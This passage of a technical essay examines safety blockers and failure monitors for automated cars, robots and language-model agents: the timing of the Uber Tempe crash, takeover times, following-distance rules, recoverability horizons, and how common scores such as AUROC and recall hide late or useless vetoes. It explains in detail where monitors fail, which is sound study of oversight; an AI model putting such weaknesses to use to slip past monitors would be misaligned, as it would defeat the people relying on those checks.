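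The NTSB gives an earlier limit for an attentive driver, about 2 seconds before impact. It appears to have counted the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop. But a car takes longer to cover a given distance while braking than at constant speed, so the brakes could take hold later. The extra 0.9 seconds is still a reasonable allowance for a driver to react and press the pedal.

Uber's system had an earlier deadline because it could not use the car's full braking power. Its braking was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. To stop in time within these limits, the system would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

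The system therefore recognised the emergency about a second too late to stop the car within its own braking limits. Full braking could still have stopped it, but with only about a tenth of a second to spare, and real brakes would probably have needed that time to build pressure. Suppressing the response then also removed the chance to slow down. When the alert sounded, the woman was less than 4 metres away.

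The car's factory-fitted AEB might have done better. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its AEB would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to move clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, physically reconstructed the crash, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

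#### The design's share of the delay and the operator's

The system's design was responsible for the 4.4 seconds of wrong predictions, the 1 second of suppressed braking and the alert that came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was also partly responsible. During an overlapping period of about 5 seconds, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show.

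The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. It lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Either blocker, the automated system or the operator, could have prevented the death by acting in time. But Uber had designed the system to leave emergencies to the operator, and the system didn't warn her until the crash was already unavoidable.

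Uber later removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It also changed how the system predicts people's movements. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that report is weak evidence about what would have happened at 45 mph.

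### How quickly people take over

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. At that speed of response, she would have needed an alert about 4.1 seconds before the impact to stop the car. An alert at the start of the suppression period, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come much too late.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, so a three-second takeover is not unusual. People tended to respond faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device.

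Some people take far longer when the takeover isn't urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph. The median time was 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times are weak evidence of how long people take in an emergency.

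At 20 m/s, a car travels 54 metres during a 2.7-second takeover and needs another 25 metres to stop, so the driver needs the alert about 4 seconds before contact. If the takeover lasts 6.1 seconds, the alert has to come more than 7 seconds before contact. The average takeover time is also a poor basis for a deadline, because about half of all takeovers may be slower.

A safety driver has a harder task than most people in these studies, who respond to an alert. If the automated system has not detected the danger, it cannot give an alert, so the safety driver has to notice both the danger and the system's failure to react. The driver may wait to see whether the car will brake by itself, which uses up some of the few seconds available for braking. Someone who is watching the road with a foot above the brake can respond faster than someone reading, but still has to decide that the system has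 failed.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automated systems that rarely fail, so supervising a car becomes harder as the car improves. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving on public roads on the evening of the crash, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and its managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy.

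After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes help with inattention but do not shorten the time an attentive person needs to understand a situation and act.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, a system that asks the driver to resume control must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop the car on its own. If a collision is imminent, the system must carry out the emergency manoeuvre itself. A human is better suited to blocking errors that develop slowly, such as the car entering a closed road, than sudden ones, such as the car failing to recognise a pedestrian until the last second.

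### A following distance based on the worst case

A car can also avoid a late veto by never getting so close that it would need one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such a rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

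d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/2b − w²/2B

where

- v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- α is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, assuming it is accelerating when the danger begins. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking as hard as the rule assumes it can. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

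Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and α = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

As long as the gap is larger than this, the rule permits any driving that stays within its limits. Once the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking at b or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is large enough again. The veto therefore comes at the last moment when this response is guaranteed to work in the worst case the rule considers. If the front car brakes less sharply than in that case, the rear car has distance to spare.

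Earlier sections showed that a moving danger can make any fixed lookahead too short. RSS avoids this by assuming limits on what other road users will do. It assumes that the front car will not brake harder than B, and it makes similar assumptions about sideways movement, junctions and people who may emerge from behind an obstruction. If another driver exceeds these limits, a car that follows the rule may still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this because no driving policy can prevent every collision when other cars surround the vehicle. They aim to guarantee that the automated car never causes an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is never in one.

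If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum distance in the example falls from 40 metres to about 13. This is enough if the road is dry and the brakes are good, but not if the rear car is on a patch of ice that the front car has already crossed. A 40-metre gap, however, is so large that other drivers may move into it, and the car then has to brake to restore the distance.

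Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that slopes, bends and changes in grip affect how hard each car can brake, and that the rear car rarely knows the front car's braking ability. Allowing for every worst case can make the gaps between cars impractically large, while smaller allowances weaken the safety guarantee. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrower categories with separate limits, but the car then has to recognise which category it is in.

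The rule also works only if the system correctly judges what is on the road. In Tempe, the automated system had measured the woman's position for more than 4 seconds but kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path. A minimum distance to obstacles in that path would not have triggered braking until the system treated her as an obstacle in it.

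## Why the usual test scores do not show late vetoes

Investigators discovered the late response in Tempe because they reconstructed a single crash down to fractions of a second. Developers rarely examine a blocker's runs that closely. They usually judge it by a score over many runs, and most common scores count a late veto as a success.

In this invented example, a team tests two blockers on the same 100 runs, all of which would end in catastrophe without a veto. Any veto that comes in time prevents the catastrophe.

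| | Blocker A | Blocker B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a veto | 99 | 70 |
| Runs with a veto in time | 40 | 70 |
| Recall | 99% | 70% |
| Catastrophes prevented | 40% | 70% |

Recall is the share of dangerous runs in which the blocker issues a veto at any point. Blocker A misses only one dangerous run, but it vetoes too late in another 59, so 60 end in catastrophe. A team that chose by recall would pick A over blocker B, even though only 30 runs end in catastrophe with B.

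Adding safe runs to the test doesn't reveal late vetoes. If each blocker raises a false alarm in 5 of 100 safe runs, 99 of A's 104 vetoes (95%) come in dangerous runs, compared with 70 of B's 75 (93%). Blocker A then also has higher precision, unless the team counts late vetoes as errors, as the researchers did in the tray experiment.

### Where the delay disappears

*SAFE* (2025), which introduced the SAFE-MLP detector, describes a common way to test robot monitors. Researchers take the monitor's highest failure score at any step of each run and measure how well these maximum scores separate failed runs from successful ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher maximum than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A monitor that reacts only at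 the last step of a failed run can still get a perfect AUROC.

The same protocol separately reports the average detection time as a fraction of the run. This average is useful for comparing monitors, but it doesn't show how many alarms came before the last safe intervention time. A monitor that raises its alarm 10% of the way through half the failed runs and 90% of the way through the others has an average of 50%. If the last safe intervention time is at 60%, half of its alarms are late.

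If the blocker imitates a person, the test usually treats that person's timing as correct. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari scheme, the human stops overseeing the agent once the blocker performs well on labelled examples held out from its training. In the invented Pong rally, a blocker that copied the overseer's late vetoes would match all 40 labels. One that vetoed "stay" from frame 10 onwards would save the point but match only 14 labels, an accuracy of 35%.

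Counting vetoed actions does not show late vetoes either. The sled's one-step blocker vetoes coasting at four cells from the edge and again at one cell. It scores two out of two because it vetoed every action that would have caused a fall at the next step, but the sled still goes over the cliff.

Test tasks hide the problem too if every catastrophe in them is locally avoidable, as in the Atari experiments.

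Many tests also run the monitor on recordings. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several existing monitors this way because they were too slow to run alongside the robot. A monitor cannot change what happens in a recording, so these tests cannot show whether an intervention would have worked. They also leave out the time the robot would have lost while the monitor was computing.

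A live test has the same weakness if it ends at the veto and counts the catastrophe as averted. It would stop with the sled four cells from the edge and record a success. The tester must continue the run with the substitute action to find out that braking no longer helps.

### Scores that take time into account

Some researchers have started to include timing in the score. Seligmann and colleagues combine precision, recall and detection time in one number called AUCPDT, where lower is better. Including detection time can reverse a comparison between two monitors. On a real-robot task with cups, a monitor called STAC had the best precision-recall score of the six tested, 0.98, but the worst AUCPDT, 0.42. Another monitor had a precision-recall score of 0.91 and the best AUCPDT, 0.27.

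This score improves when alarms come earlier, but it doesn't include the deadline after which catastrophe is unavoidable. Moving an alarm two seconds earlier improves the score whether the change makes the alarm early enough to prevent catastrophe or it was early enough already.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a failure as detected early only if the first alarm comes at or before a marked failure time. None of the four earlier detectors they review had been fully tested this way for each failed run. Tests of two had used marked failure times, but only for averages or illustrations.

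The failure time is the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, it is the point at which a human operator would take over. If the robot is merely too slow, it is the end of the run, so every alarm counts as early. Gemini, a language model, marked these times from videos.

To check how much the result depended on these marks, the researchers moved every failure time later. All the monitors scored better, but the slower ones gained more. In simulation, on tasks not used in training, a two-second shift added 2.1 to 2.4 points to the new monitor's score and 3.5 to 4.0 points to that of SAFE-LSTM, an existing detector, but the new monitor kept its rank. On the real robot, where the new monitor had led by less than a point, a one-second shift put SAFE-LSTM ahead.

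Which monitor scores best can therefore depend on where the deadline is set, and a visible mistake is often the wrong place to set it. Liu and colleagues measured timely recall, whose deadline is closer to the right one because it depends on whether a repair still works.

### Replaying saved states

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested existing monitors by checking what could still have been done at each point of a run. It used two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that adds disturbances such as sensor noise to an existing set of tasks.

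The robot first carried out each task normally, with a limit of 220 steps, while the researchers saved the complete state of the robot, simulator and model every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored these checkpoints and tried two options from each:

- Continue. The robot carries on as before.
- Recover. The robot freezes, in some cases lowers its arm and opens the gripper, then pulls back, waits briefly and resumes the task. This fixed routine takes 20 or 30 steps.

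Small random changes to the arm's movements made the replays differ. Each option got four replays per checkpoint, or 16 if the result was close to the boundary. Each replay had to finish within the time left in the original run. The study produced 128,340 replays from 1,562 runs, 262 of which had failed.

A checkpoint counts as recoverable if at least one available option has an estimated success rate of 50% or more. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so a few lucky replays are not enough to make a checkpoint count as recoverable. The latest recoverable checkpoint is called the recoverability horizon, and it is a measured version of the last safe intervention time, based on that 50% threshold.

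OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of them had any checkpoint from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding the recovery routine raised this to 34. The other 32 had no recoverable checkpoint even with the routine, so an alarm at any saved checkpoint would have come too late.

In the 14 runs that were recoverable by continuing, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped the object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop. The robot had usually lost its chance of succeeding unaided well before the drop, even though an alarm at the drop might look prompt to someone watching the video.

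In 13 runs that could be saved either by continuing or by using the recovery routine, the routine shifted the deadline for recovery by a median of 40 steps, making it later in 11 runs and earlier in two. The routine was not always an improvement. With π0.5, each option could save 25 of 55 failures, but the median deadline was step 90 for continuing and step 70 for the routine. With a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

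The study also found that an intervention sometimes failed at one checkpoint but worked at a later one. In a closer examination of 20 failures, with 32 replays per checkpoint, the recovery routine showed this pattern in eight. A binary search like the one in the tray experiment could stop at the wrong boundary in such a run. Testing every saved checkpoint avoids this but requires many more replays.

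The measurements appear to be reliable within the simulator. All 3,000 replays that the researchers ran as a check reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. In the closer examination, using more replays changed the verdict on fewer than 2% of checkpoints.

### Late alarms and random alarms

The researchers then compared the horizons with the alarms of several monitors. One measures how long the robot's hand has hardly moved, another checks for jerky commands, and a third, used only with π0.5, measures how much several proposed actions disagree. The others follow the SAFE design and use the model's internal representations. When the robot simply continued, every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and a horizon.

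Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn against reading this as strong evidence that the monitors are slow. They also generated alarms at random times, and in the OpenVLA-OFT settings about 73% of those came after the horizon in recoverable failures, because the horizon tends to come early. If it is at step 44 of 220, four-fifths of the run lies after it, so an alarm at a random step will usually be late.

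On LIBERO-Plus, the SAFE-style monitors were good at telling failed runs from successful ones, but the timing of their alarms was within the range expected of random alarms. The alarms came late partly because these failures quickly become irrecoverable, so a better recovery routine might help more than a faster monitor.

Differences in run length also inflated the usual detection score, AUROC, in this study. Every failed run ended at the 220-step limit, while successful runs ended when the robot finished. A program that only counted steps could therefore separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers restricted the hand-movement monitor to an early part of each task, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, which shows that most of its apparent ability to detect failures had come from run length.

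### High scores and higher costs

Even when alarms come in time, acting on them can be a bad choice if they interrupt too many runs that were going well. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore calculated whether acting on the alarms would reduce the total cost of completing a task. In their main calculation, an alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. They assign a cost of 1 unit to a reset and 0.1 to the time of a typical successful run.

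For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the hand-movement monitor detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133. Stopping there saved the remaining 87 steps, a gain of about 0.09 units. A false alarm lost about 1.24 units because it required a reset and a new attempt that might also fail. One false alarm therefore cancelled the gain from nearly 14 detected failures.

About 14% of runs failed in this setting. With these figures, the monitor lowers the overall cost only if it raises false alarms in fewer than 1.01% of successful runs. The researchers had set it to a target of 5% on one set of runs, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms added 0.08 units to the cost of each completed task. Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would lower the overall cost only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 3%.

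The researchers then checked whether the usual scores would have led to the same decision. They judged 15 combinations of a monitor and a test setting by five criteria: three versions of AUROC, AUCPDT, and the share of alarms before the horizon. A monitor passed a criterion if it was clearly better than the reference value.

| What the researchers compared | Monitors passed |
|---|---|
| Five detection and timing criteria | 61 of 75 verdicts |
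| Cost compared with never intervening | 0 of 15 verdicts |
| Cost compared with random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 verdicts |

The SAFE-style monitors passed all 30 of their detection and timing verdicts and none of their cost verdicts. A clock that stopped the robot at a fixed step, without using sensors, passed 14 of 20 detection and timing verdicts. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the clock also had a lower cost than the hand-movement monitor.

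Beating random alarms did not show that a monitor worked either. The researchers made a deliberately bad monitor by reversing the scores of the one that tracks hand movement. It failed every detection and timing test, but in all four settings it had a lower penalty than random alarms raised at the same rate.

In this calculation a reset always gives the robot a new attempt, however late it comes, so the zero in the table does not mean that all the alarms came too late. The hand-movement monitor lost much of its value by waiting, but one SAFE-style monitor instead raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs, when the intended rate was 5%. Sending the alarms to the recovery routine instead of a reset reduced the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor was clearly worth using in the two main settings.

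The result also depends on how much harm a failure does. Here a failed run wastes time and requires another attempt. If a failure injured someone, preventing it would justify far more false alarms, so the result doesn't count against using blockers to prevent catastrophes. Even in this study, a SAFE-style monitor reduced losses in three of six tests with the weakened model, which failed more often.

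Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe the 61 and the 0 as tallies over related scores and overlapping test sets, not independent statistical tests. They used two models and one scripted recovery, all in simulation. On real hardware, delays, damage and the resources needed for a reset could change both the deadlines and the verdicts.

### Accurate predictions that prevent little

A similar gap exists for language-model agents. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored agents to the same point in simulated household tasks and compared continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They also trained a program to predict whether the agent would fail if it continued.

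Among states with a predicted risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two groups were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. A high risk of failure can mean that the agent needs help now, or that help is no longer worthwhile.

More accurate probabilities do not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated another score, the agent's confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it did not improve. Training the program to predict the value of handing over instead, with the same inputs and type of model, reduced the average loss relative to the best available action from 0.513 to 0.094.

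Some tasks may have been too hard for the expert from the start, so the states where quitting was best don't all show that the handover came too late. Blaming the delay would require evidence that an earlier handover in the same run would have succeeded.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where intervening made matters much worse. The critic, a small language model trained to predict whether an agent will fail, had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

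On a set of questions that require several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the system undid its actions, while another agent's rate stayed at 70%. Vasudev and colleagues explain such differences by comparing each task with and without the critic.

| Without intervention | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not rescued | Recovery |
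| Succeeds | Disruption | Unharmed |

If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention recovers, and d the share of successful tasks that it disrupts, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, because so few tasks were going well that even a high disruption rate did little damage. With the same r and d, intervention would be harmful if fewer than about 82% of tasks failed without it.

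A late veto belongs in the "not rescued" cell, because the task would have failed anyway. The large losses in this study came from disruption. On the question-answering tasks, every observed case of harm followed interventions at the agent's first or second step, and the agent would have answered correctly without them. In one example, an agent immediately gave the right English spelling of a Cantonese slang term. After three interventions, it returned the Chinese characters instead, which the test counted as wrong.

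Earlier intervention would not have helped these agents. One of them succeeded 57% of the time without a critic and 51% with one. Allowing the critic to act only after step 5 raised the success rate to 53%. Intervening at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave 49%.

On the household tasks, where most attempts failed anyway, waiting had the opposite effect. The success rate was 7% to 8% when the system could undo actions at any step, 4% when it could intervene only late, and about 6% without intervention. This fits the idea that late interventions rescue fewer runs, but the differences are close to the smallest the study could reliably detect.

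Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even with perfect prediction, intervening only in question-answering tasks that were going to fail would raise success rates by just 4 to 8 percentage points. They attribute this small gain to the agents' difficulty in using a correction halfway through a task. They did not replay the failures with earlier interventions, so some of the interventions that failed to rescue a task may have come too late.

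### What an adequate test records

To detect late vetoes, a test must follow each run to its end, with the blocker's substitute action in place, and record whether the catastrophe happened. Running the same tasks without the blocker shows which outcomes it changed. For blocker A in the invented example, the test would count 60 catastrophes instead of one missed danger. The test should also include safe runs, because they are the only runs in which a blocker can do harm by interrupting.

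The tester also needs the lead time for every dangerous run:

lead time = last safe intervention time − time of the veto

The tester also has to subtract the delay before the substitute action takes effect, unless the last safe intervention time already accounts for it. A negative lead time means a late veto. The individual values matter more than their average. If blocker A has 20 steps to spare in the 40 runs it saves and is 5 steps late in the other 59, its average lead time is about 5 steps, even though most of its vetoes are late.

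To find the last safe intervention time, the tester restores earlier states of the same run and tries the interventions available to the blocker. These replays also help distinguish late vetoes from bad substitutes by showing whether another action would still have worked at the moment of the veto. If none would, but something worked ten steps earlier, the veto was late. If nothing works at any saved state, the tester needs to start the run earlier or give the blocker better controls. At least some of the dangers in the test should have a deadline well before the catastrophe, or the tester will learn little from the lead times.

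Random alarms on the same runs, at the same overall rate, provide a baseline for a blocker's timing. Blocker A's 40 timely vetoes in 100 dangerous runs would be no evidence of good timing if random alarms came in time in 45. If random alarms came in time in only 5, blocker A would be detecting real warning signs, but too slowly in most runs. A comparison with no blocker is still necessary, because even the reversed monitor in the robot study did better than random alarms.

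## Vetoing earlier and what it costs

The obvious way to fix a late veto is to forbid irrecoverable states as well as catastrophes. The blocker then refuses the action that makes the catastrophe unavoidable, instead of the one that completes it. If outcomes don't depend on chance and the blocker has the exact boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states, this always works and never raises a false alarm. Early vetoes cause problems because real blockers have only an estimate of that boundary.

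### Why a safe action always remains

Let s be a recoverable state. By definition, some endless sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … starting from s avoids the catastrophe. Let s′ = T(s, a₀) be the state after the first action. The remaining actions a₁, a₂, … avoid the catastrophe from s′, so s′ is also recoverable. Every recoverable state therefore has at least one action that leads to a recoverable state.

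The blocker vetoes any action that leads to a catastrophic or irrecoverable state and substitutes one that leads to a recoverable state. If the run starts in a recoverable state, it therefore stays in recoverable states at every step and never reaches the catastrophe. The blocker needs to check only the next state, because the backward computation has already identified which states are irrecoverable.

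In the sled example, this blocker vetoes coasting at d = 8 and brakes instead, because d = 4 is irrecoverable at speed 4. It brakes again at d = 5 and d = 3. By d = 2 the sled has slowed to speed 1 and can safely coast one more cell, so the blocker allows that and then brakes, stopping the sled one cell from the edge.

The blocker raises no false alarms, because it vetoes only actions that would have made the catastrophe certain, and a run that would have ended well contains no such action.

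### When the boundary is wrong

The proof shows that a safe action exists, but the blocker still needs a model to find that action and locate the boundary. The model can place the boundary too early or too late.

Suppose the sled's brake lowers its speed by 1 per step, but the blocker's model uses 2. The blocker then classifies d = 4 at speed 4 as recoverable, permits the coast from d = 8, and vetoes for the first time at d = 4. The sled can no longer stop in time by then, so the veto comes too late even though the designer forbade irrecoverable states.

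Now suppose the model includes a one-step braking delay that doesn't exist. The blocker vetoes the harmless coast from d = 12. If the agent was going to brake at d = 8 anyway, the veto is a false alarm.

The substitute action must also work when the blocker sends it. If the brake fails at d = 8, the sled reaches d = 4 no matter how accurate the boundary is.

### Small risks add up

When outcomes depend on chance, few actions are completely safe, so the blocker usually has to permit some risk. If every step carries a probability p of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n steps is

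1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 1% per step compounds to about 63% over 100 steps. To keep the total at 5%, the blocker could permit only about 0.05% per step.

Looking further ahead does not remove this problem. The blockers in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculate an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, which it may not do. Suppose the agent can either wait safely or take a shortcut with a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of 100 steps. The blocker calculates a 1% risk for each shortcut because it counts every later step as a wait. With a threshold of 1%, it permits all 100 shortcuts, even though the risk accumulates.

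A designer can prevent this by setting a risk budget for the whole run and deducting the risk of each permitted action from it. Early shortcuts then leave less of the budget for later ones, and the agent may have to stop taking shortcuts before it has finished its task.

### Checking where the agent is heading

Weakening an agent's brakes, with nothing else changed, can make a timely veto come too late. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck could stop from full speed in a single step in one version, but needed about 13 steps in the other. A blocker modelled on the one by Saunders and colleagues, which checked only the immediate action, prevented the catastrophes when the brakes were strong but not when they were weak.

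Xu and colleagues' own blocker uses a learned model to check where the agent is heading:

1. A human labels examples of the catastrophe, and several neural networks learn to recognise it.
2. Before each action, the blocker predicts the next several states on the assumption that the agent continues with its current policy.
3. If the estimated probability of catastrophe passes a threshold anywhere along this path, the blocker vetoes the action.
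4. A planner then tries many sequences of actions in the model. It favours sequences that make progress on the task and stay far from known dangers, and carries out the first action of the best one.
5. The blocker repeats the check at the next step.

This avoids the labelling problem in the Pong example. The overseer has to recognise only the catastrophe, because the model identifies when it became unavoidable. Each label took about 0.1 seconds. Human oversight lasted about three hours each for the puck and a robot arm, and about five hours for a four-legged robot.

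With this blocker, the puck had almost no catastrophes in either version. The simpler blocker also failed on the arm and on both tasks with the four-legged robot, where the new one had far fewer catastrophes. The two methods also differed in their penalties and exploration, so lookahead may not account for the whole gain. The simpler blocker's results with strong and weak brakes are better evidence that timing was the problem.

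Once the lookahead was long enough, extending it further mainly added computation. Widening the zone of heavy penalties around the forbidden area had a more serious drawback, because it slowed the agent's learning. Beyond a certain width, it also stopped reducing catastrophes. Xu and colleagues chose a fixed lookahead for each task and say that future versions should adapt it.

### Making irrecoverable states unattractive

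Thomas and colleagues train the agent itself to stay out of irrecoverable states, without a separate blocker. The agent records an episode, updates a model of its environment, and uses the model to simulate short continuations from recorded states. It then learns from both the real and simulated experience. During training, a run that reaches a violation stays there, and the agent is penalized with a reward of −C at every later step.

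The penalty has to be large enough that no reward earned beforehand can compensate for it. Suppose every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max. At best, an action that enters an irrecoverable state earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on, a discounted total of

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ)/(1 − γ)

An action that keeps the run recoverable can earn at least r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The second total is always larger if

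C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. A catastrophe that takes longer to arrive needs a much larger penalty because the agent discounts the penalty more heavily.

This guarantee needs an accurate model. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a model that gives a set of possible next states, as long as the set always contains the true one and the agent plans for the worst of them. Their experiments test a less cautious method than the one in the proof, averaging the predictions because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

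In simulations of four robots, the method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. Raising C reduced violations further, but the agent took longer to learn the task.

A more basic difficulty arises when outcomes depend on chance. An action with a risk just below the permitted threshold has nearly the same expected penalty as one just above it, so a small difference in reward can make the riskier action more attractive. Thomas and colleagues sketch a penalty for this case in an appendix, but the derivation appears to fail. It divides by qγᴴ − p, which is negative because, as they note, q cannot exceed p. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, and with ordinary rewards no positive penalty then satisfies it.

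### Estimating how likely failure is

A blocker can also learn the risk of future failure directly, without predicting each state on the way. *Recovery RL*, the 2020 method in which a second policy takes over when the risk is too high, uses such an estimate. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. A violation has a risk of 1, and any other state has a risk of

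γₛ × (expected risk at the next step)

where γₛ is a discount between 0 and 1. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps therefore has a risk of γₛᵏ.

This discount can produce late vetoes. When Thomas and colleagues tested Recovery RL on a hopping robot, they tuned γₛ to 0.6 and the threshold for a takeover to 0.3. A fall that is certain to happen then has a discounted risk of 0.36 two steps ahead but only 0.22 three steps ahead, so the recovery policy would not take over until two steps before the fall. With the settings for their other three robots, it would take over between one and three steps before a failure. Thomas and colleagues' own method looked ten steps ahead on the same robots.

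A neural network approximates these values, so takeovers may have come earlier or later. A higher γₛ would make takeovers happen earlier, but it would also give more weight to distant failures that the agent might still avoid.

The estimate also has to be learned from failures. Luo and Ma point out that methods of this kind learn what is unsafe by comparing safe runs with unsafe ones. Even on a simple pendulum, the methods they tested needed at least 80 unsafe runs.

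Honari and colleagues use the risk estimate to adjust the agent's rewards, and add Thomas and colleagues' penalty for actual violations. A setting in their method controls how much the agent favours safety over reward. A less cautious setting led to fewer violations for a simulated two-legged walker, while a four-legged robot did better with more caution. They suggest the robots' different dynamics explain this, so a designer cannot assume that a more cautious setting will always be safer.

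### Certifying a region before exploring it

Luo and Ma tried to avoid all violations, including during training. One of their tasks shows why this is difficult. A motor has to balance a pole that must not tilt more than about 86° from vertical, but the motor is too weak to hold it beyond about 24°. If the pole is motionless at 30°, it is still far from the limit, but the motor can no longer stop it from falling past that limit.

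Their method learns a barrier certificate, which here is a function h that is positive or zero in a region the agent may use. It must meet three conditions:

- h is at least 0 at the start of the run.
- h is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- If h is at least 0 now, it is still at least 0 after the policy's next action, for every next state the model considers possible.

A policy that meets these conditions never leaves the region, for the same reason that the blocker in the proof never leaves the recoverable states. The region can be smaller than the full set of recoverable states, so the designer doesn't have to find the exact boundary of that set.

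Training starts with a policy that is safe but achieves almost nothing. The agent explores with small variations on this policy and rejects any that might take it outside the region. It uses the new data to improve its model, then searches for states where the certificate fails and corrects the certificate. As the model improves, the region can grow, and the agent can learn a more rewarding policy inside it.

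Luo and Ma's method had no safety violations on any of the four tasks, while the methods they compared it with had many. The tradeoff was lower rewards on two tasks, where an agent trained without safety constraints did best. When they replaced the learned certificate with a handwritten one, the agent had many violations and low rewards.

The four tasks describe the state with only two to four numbers. Luo and Ma say that learning a sufficiently accurate model becomes much harder when the state has more dimensions. The certificate is also only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and they had no guarantee that this estimate was accurate. Zero violations in these experiments therefore do not prove that the method would have none on a complex robot.

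### Finding the fatal step afterwards

A person can often tell from a recording whether a robot was already stuck. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) use these judgments to teach robots to avoid states they cannot leave without help, such as when a mug has fallen off a table.

Once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about 15 checks for a recording of 25,000 steps. If the person judges each checked state correctly, this search cannot stop at the wrong boundary, unlike the search in the tray experiment.

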